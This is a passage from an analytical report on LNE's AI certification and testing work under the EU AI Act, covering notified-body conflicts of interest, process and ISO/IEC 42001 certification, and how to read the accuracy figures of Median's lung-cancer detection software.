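Article 31 restricts several of these combinations. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity, particularly consultancy, that could compromise their judgement in the assessments they are appointed to do.

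Standards work is the easiest of LNE's roles to defend. Article 31 requires notified bodies to take part in European standardisation, directly or through representatives, or at least to keep up with the relevant standards. Every other assessor on the committee shares LNE's interest in strict standards, while developers have an interest in looser ones.

Paid evaluations are a harder case. The fee alone does not disqualify LNE, since providers pay notified bodies too, but the work it does for the fee might. Suppose a company asks LNE in March to test a prototype that recognises faces, and LNE reports that the error rate doubles in poor light. Here LNE has only measured the system. If LNE's engineers then recommend new training images and a different threshold for declaring a match, and the company follows the advice, the engineers have helped develop the system and could not credibly assess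 it in November.

Evaluations often fall between testing and consultancy. A competent developer can work out what to fix from a detailed breakdown of errors, even if the laboratory recommends nothing. Article 31 does not specify how detailed a test report may be before it becomes consultancy, so Cofrac and the notifying authority would have to settle this in practice. A workable rule would allow LNE to report how a system performs but not to recommend changes. LNE would also have to refuse to formally assess any system on which it had given specific advice.

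The international standard for organisations that certify products, ISO/IEC 17065, already contains similar safeguards. It forbids certifiers to advise clients on the products they certify and requires them to keep identifying risks to their impartiality. The person who reviews the evidence and decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. These rules work only if LNE keeps a complete record of past clients and checks it before accepting a job. The check should cover other companies in LNE's group, such as the cybersecurity venture BYCYB, because a developer could buy advice from one company and a certificate from another.

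Through its work for INESIA, the AI Office and the surveillance authorities, LNE could learn how authorities plan to test products and use that knowledge to attract paying customers. Helping these bodies does not obviously breach Article 31, because they are not providers selling high-risk systems. Strictly limiting who sees the information, or publishing the methods, would remove LNE's advantage.

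With the NoLeFa tools, market surveillance could also miss the same problems as LNE's own tests. If LNE's method for testing face recognition overlooked a group of people for whom the system works badly, a surveillance tool based on that method would overlook them too, even if everyone acted in good faith. Independent laboratories should therefore test the tools, and authorities should use at least one method that LNE did not develop when they examine a system it has certified.

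The last conflict of interest concerns the state. LNE answers to the economy ministry, which also contains the DGE and the DGCCRF. If France placed its notifying authority in that ministry, the ministry would decide whether its own laboratory may enter a market, and then monitor both the laboratory and its private competitors. Article 28 forbids conflicts of interest between a notifying authority and the bodies it appoints. Leaving the assessment to Cofrac would help, and other member states could object to a weak appointment. Placing the authority outside the economy ministry would be simpler, if Parliament is willing to reopen the division of powers that delayed the French plan.

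## How LNE assesses AI developers and systems today

LNE already certifies the processes companies use to develop AI, certifies their management systems under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and tests individual AI systems. Customers buy all three services voluntarily, and LNE needs no appointment under the AI Act to provide them. The certificates cover how a company works, so only the tests measure how well a system performs.

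### Certifying how a company develops AI

LNE set up a working group in October 2020 to write criteria for certifying AI developers. According to the AI news site ActuIA, its members included Orange, Thales, Schneider Electric, Capgemini and smaller firms such as Axionable, which sells AI services and advice. LNE opened a trial version to public consultation until 21 May 2021 and launched the scheme that July. Axionable then won the first certificate, ActuIA reported. The company had months to adapt its methods to criteria it was helping to write, though this doesn't prove that the audit was lenient.

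LNE certifies AI processes rather than products. In *AI Processes Certification*, Delaborde (2023), who heads LNE's AI evaluation department, lists the cost of testing, the test methods and the differences between sectors as obstacles to certifying products. Process criteria can apply to every sector because they set objectives and leave the technical solution to the developer, who must document and justify it. The scheme covers machine learning, including systems that combine it with expert rules.

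The criteria follow a system through four stages. The table sets the main points of Delaborde's outline beside the nearest requirements in the Act.

| Stage | What LNE looks for | Nearest requirement in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Written specifications, acceptance criteria agreed with the customer, a preliminary risk analysis | Risk management (Article 9) |
| Development | Representative and well-labelled data, independent training and test sets, checks that the model has not just memorised its examples, archived models | Data quality (Article 10) and technical documentation (Article 11) |
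| Evaluation | A written protocol and metrics, robustness tests, repeatable measurements, separate roles for developers and evaluators | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) |
| Maintenance | Control of any learning after deployment, communication with users | Monitoring after sale (Article 72) |

A product sheet then tells customers the system's intended use, limits, performance and risks, much as the Act's instructions for use must.

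The match with the Act is partial. Delaborde's outline has no heading for human oversight or automatic logs of a system's operation, both of which the Act requires for high-risk systems. Under LNE's scheme, the developer also agrees the acceptance criteria with the customer, while the Act is meant to protect people outside the contract too, such as patients and job applicants.

agrifoodTEF's *Certification of AI processes by LNE*, an entry in the catalogue of an EU testing programme for farming and food, describes the certificate as in line with the Act on technical documentation and AI processes. That is a narrower claim than compliance with the whole Act. However close the match, the certificate gives no presumption of conformity, because LNE's criteria are neither a harmonised standard nor common specifications. A provider can reuse the documents it prepared for LNE in its own internal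 control. European standards such as EN 18286 may eventually replace the criteria.

An audit begins with a quote and a review of the company's documents. Auditors then visit the company, note where it does not meet the criteria and write a report. LNE considers what the company has done about each problem, and a committee decides whether to issue the certificate. Follow-up audits take place after 12 and 24 months, and a renewal audit after three years.

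Suppose a company has a rule that no patient's scans may appear in both its training and test data. The auditor asks for the records of one project and finds the same patient's scans in both. The company must separate the data and repeat its test. The audit has caught an error that would have inflated the company's results, but it hasn't measured the software's accuracy.

### Certifying the management system

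ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs its AI, for example how it manages risks and improves its procedures over time. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* explains that organisations that only use AI can also apply. A bank that buys all its AI from suppliers could therefore get this certificate, even though it has no development process for LNE to certify.

The auditor reviews the documents and the organisation's readiness, then examines the management system on site. A committee considers the file before LNE announces its decision. Follow-up audits run on the same three-year cycle as for process certification. LNE also sells preparatory help and mock audits, which again raises the problem of advising and assessing the same client.

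LNE recommends taking both certificates. The process certificate covers data and testing in more detail, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers the wider organisation. Even together, they include no independent measurement of any system, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity either.

### Testing the system itself

LNE's engineers test software for tasks such as translation, speaker recognition and image analysis, as well as robots. They test the robots in LE.IA, LNE's AI evaluation laboratory. *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d’essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025), a report by state inspectors to the economy ministry, describes the laboratory. One platform, in use since 2023, runs a robot's algorithm through up to several million variations of a simulated environment. Another, which opened in May 2024, feeds simulated surroundings to the real machine, so engineers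 can also measure its reaction time and the effect of its on-board computing power. LNE plans a third for physical tests on rough ground or with door handles and valves. Simulation lets engineers repeat rare or dangerous situations exactly, but the quality of the results depends on how accurate the simulation is.

Medical imaging software needs to be tested differently, on scans for which the tester already knows the correct answers. The French company Median Technologies makes eyonis LCS, which finds nodules (small growths) in CT scans of the lungs and rates how likely each is to be cancer. LNE's customer leaflet *Nos clients témoignent* (April 2026) describes two jobs LNE did for the company.

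The first was a review of how Median designs, develops and evaluates its AI. LNE asked for documents similar to the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. After reading them, LNE staff spent a day with the teams that designed the system, then wrote a report on how mature the company's processes were.

LNE then tested performance, based on Article 15. Each of the software's four functions had an evaluation plan that defined the task, the input and output data, the metrics and the protocol. For detection, the plan might define the task as marking every nodule between 4 and 30 millimetres across. The input would be a CT scan, and the correct output would be a list of locations agreed by several radiologists. The metrics could be the share of nodules found and the number of false marks per scan. The protocol would specify the software version, the choice of scans and how close a mark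 must be to a nodule to count.

LNE carried out the plans for two of the most critical functions and got results similar to Median's. This suggests that Median measured its system competently. Median also takes it as proof that its software performs as well in the real world, but showing that would require scans from hospitals that supplied none of Median's data. The leaflet doesn't include LNE's figures or the origin of the test scans.

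LNE's subsidiary GMED also certified Median's quality management system under ISO 13485, the standard for medical devices, as Median Technologies (2026) announced in March. By July GMED had granted the certification for the software's CE mark, according to HLTH's *Median Technologies’ eyonis® LCS Receives CE Marking Following FDA Clearance* (2026). Neither decision was an assessment under the AI Act. Median credits LNE's staff with suggesting approaches it had not considered, so one part of the group advised a developer that another part certified. LNE's ethics committee advises its director general on conflicts of interest. In 2025 de Mercey and Pillet recommended attaching the committee to the board instead.

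### What a sensitivity of 93.3% means

In a press release, Median Technologies (2026) reports a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 92.4% for the software. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of cancers the software finds, and specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it correctly clears. The company calls these manufacturer values, and the release does not attribute them to LNE.

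As with the names in court rulings, the margin of error depends on the size of the test, here the number of cancers. The usual approximation for the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of cancers. Median's release does not give n, so the sample sizes here are illustrative. If the software found 140 of 150 cancers, its sensitivity would be 93.3% with a margin of about 4.0 percentage points, which puts the true value somewhere between 89.3% and 97.3%. With 1,500 cancers the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points, for a range of 92.0% to 94.6%. A hospital that insists on at least 90% could rely on the larger test but not on the smaller one.

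Large test sets are hard to assemble because cancer is rare even among people invited for screening. If one in 100 has it, a tester needs about 150,000 people to find 1,500 cancers. Developers therefore often add cancer cases to their test sets.

Median did this for the US regulator, the FDA (2026), whose clearance letter is dated 6 February. Innolitics, a website that summarises FDA clearances, reports a test on 1,147 patients, of whom 342 had cancer. Sensitivity was 84.5%, with a range of 80.2% to 88.2%, and specificity was 80.3%. The gap between 84.5% and 93.3% is too wide to be explained by chance variation in the lower figure. Median calculated the higher figure on a reference population for screening, while the FDA test set had a deliberately altered mix of nodule sizes and shapes. Extra cancers alone would not change sensitivity, but nodules that are harder to assess would, and so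 would a different cut-off for calling a nodule suspicious. If a buyer compares one product's 93.3% with a rival's 85%, the difference may come only from the scans used in each test.

Median also reports that 99.9% of the people its software clears have no cancer. If one in 100 people screened has cancer, software that cleared everyone would score 99% on the same measure. Among 10,000 such people, a system with Median's published figures would find about 93 of the 100 cancers and wrongly flag about 750 people. Only about one in nine of the people it flagged would have cancer.

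Radiologists make the final judgement, so their results with the software matter too, and a test of the software alone cannot measure them. In another study that Innolitics summarises, 16 US radiologists read 480 patient images with and without the software. With it, their specificity rose modestly, from 49.5% to 53.6%. Their sensitivity also rose, from 92.5% to 93.8%, but that difference could be due to chance.

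### How an assessment can mislead

A company with sound processes can still sell a weak system. Suppose a developer and its customer agree that the software needs to find only 80% of cancers. The developer records the target, trains on good data, tests carefully and measures 81%. An auditor might question the risk analysis behind the target, but the company has done what it set out to do. Delaborde says the certificate is "not meant to certify the AI product itself". Buyers should rely on that description rather than LNE's page on ISO/IEC 42001, which is less precise and describes process certification as "reliably demonstrating the levels of performance" of AI products.

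The weak point of a performance test is its test data. The US clearance for Median's software covers people at higher risk of lung cancer and excludes pure ground-glass nodules, which look like hazy spots with no solid part. A test set drawn up within those limits can't show how many ground-glass cancers the software would miss. It might also lack scans from a type of scanner that a particular hospital uses. Testers can look for such problems by reporting results separately for each scanner, hospital and group of patients, although each group then contains fewer cancers, so its results have a wider margin of error.

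Even a good test becomes out of date when the developer changes the system. If radiologists complained about false alarms, the developer might raise the score at which the software flags a nodule as suspicious. That change would improve specificity but reduce sensitivity, and the old test report would no longer describe the product on sale. LNE's maintenance criteria are meant to control such changes, but follow-up audits happen only once a year and check the company's procedures. A buyer should ask which version LNE tested and whether anyone has repeated the test since.

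### Is there a market?

Public evidence on certificates is limited. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* quotes three satisfied customers (Axionable, the construction company Colas and the data laboratory of the bank Crédit Agricole) but does not give the total number of certificates.

LNE's count of evaluations is larger but hard to interpret. Delaborde put it at more than 950 systems in May 2023, and LNE used the same figure in its March 2024 brochure, so either LNE evaluated few systems in those ten months or it did not update the figure. Its certification page gives "more than 900". The count also covers more than a decade of work and doesn't separate evaluations for paying customers from those for research projects.

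The state inspection is better evidence because the inspectors, De Mercey and Pillet, had access to LNE's managers and accounts. They found that research on AI evaluation was growing. It brought in €1.153 million in 2024 from 19 contracts, €120,000 more than the year before. But commercial AI work stalled that year when public contracts ended and LNE could not replace them. For comparison, LNE's commercial revenue across all fields was €47 million, and one contract to check breathalysers for the interior ministry was worth €2 million a year.

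LNE acknowledged to the inspectors that commercial demand had not materialised and that its AI requests came more from public authorities. The inspectors also blamed uncertainty about the AI Act, especially among small companies. Public money supports some of the existing demand. Median bought its evaluations through TEF-Health, an EU programme that pays part of the cost for smaller companies, so its purchases don't show that others would pay full price.

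Tight public funding also affects LNE's standards work. Its experts spent 7,585 hours in committees in 2024, against a target of 11,000. LNE attributed the shortfall to cuts after energy prices rose. Its new contract with the state lowers the target to 7,000 hours. LNE is leaving committees on subjects such as toy safety but staying on those for AI, where the rules could eventually create work for its laboratories.

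The inspectors sent a draft to LNE's director general, Thomas Grenon, in July 2025. They reported no substantive disagreement and changed some wording at the suggestion of LNE and the DGE. LNE was then reviewing its AI strategy and planned to keep looking for customers for its robot-testing platform. Median had sought LNE's help because it expected the Act's high-risk obligations to apply in 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed those obligations, so companies that were waiting for the rules have less reason to pay for an evaluation.
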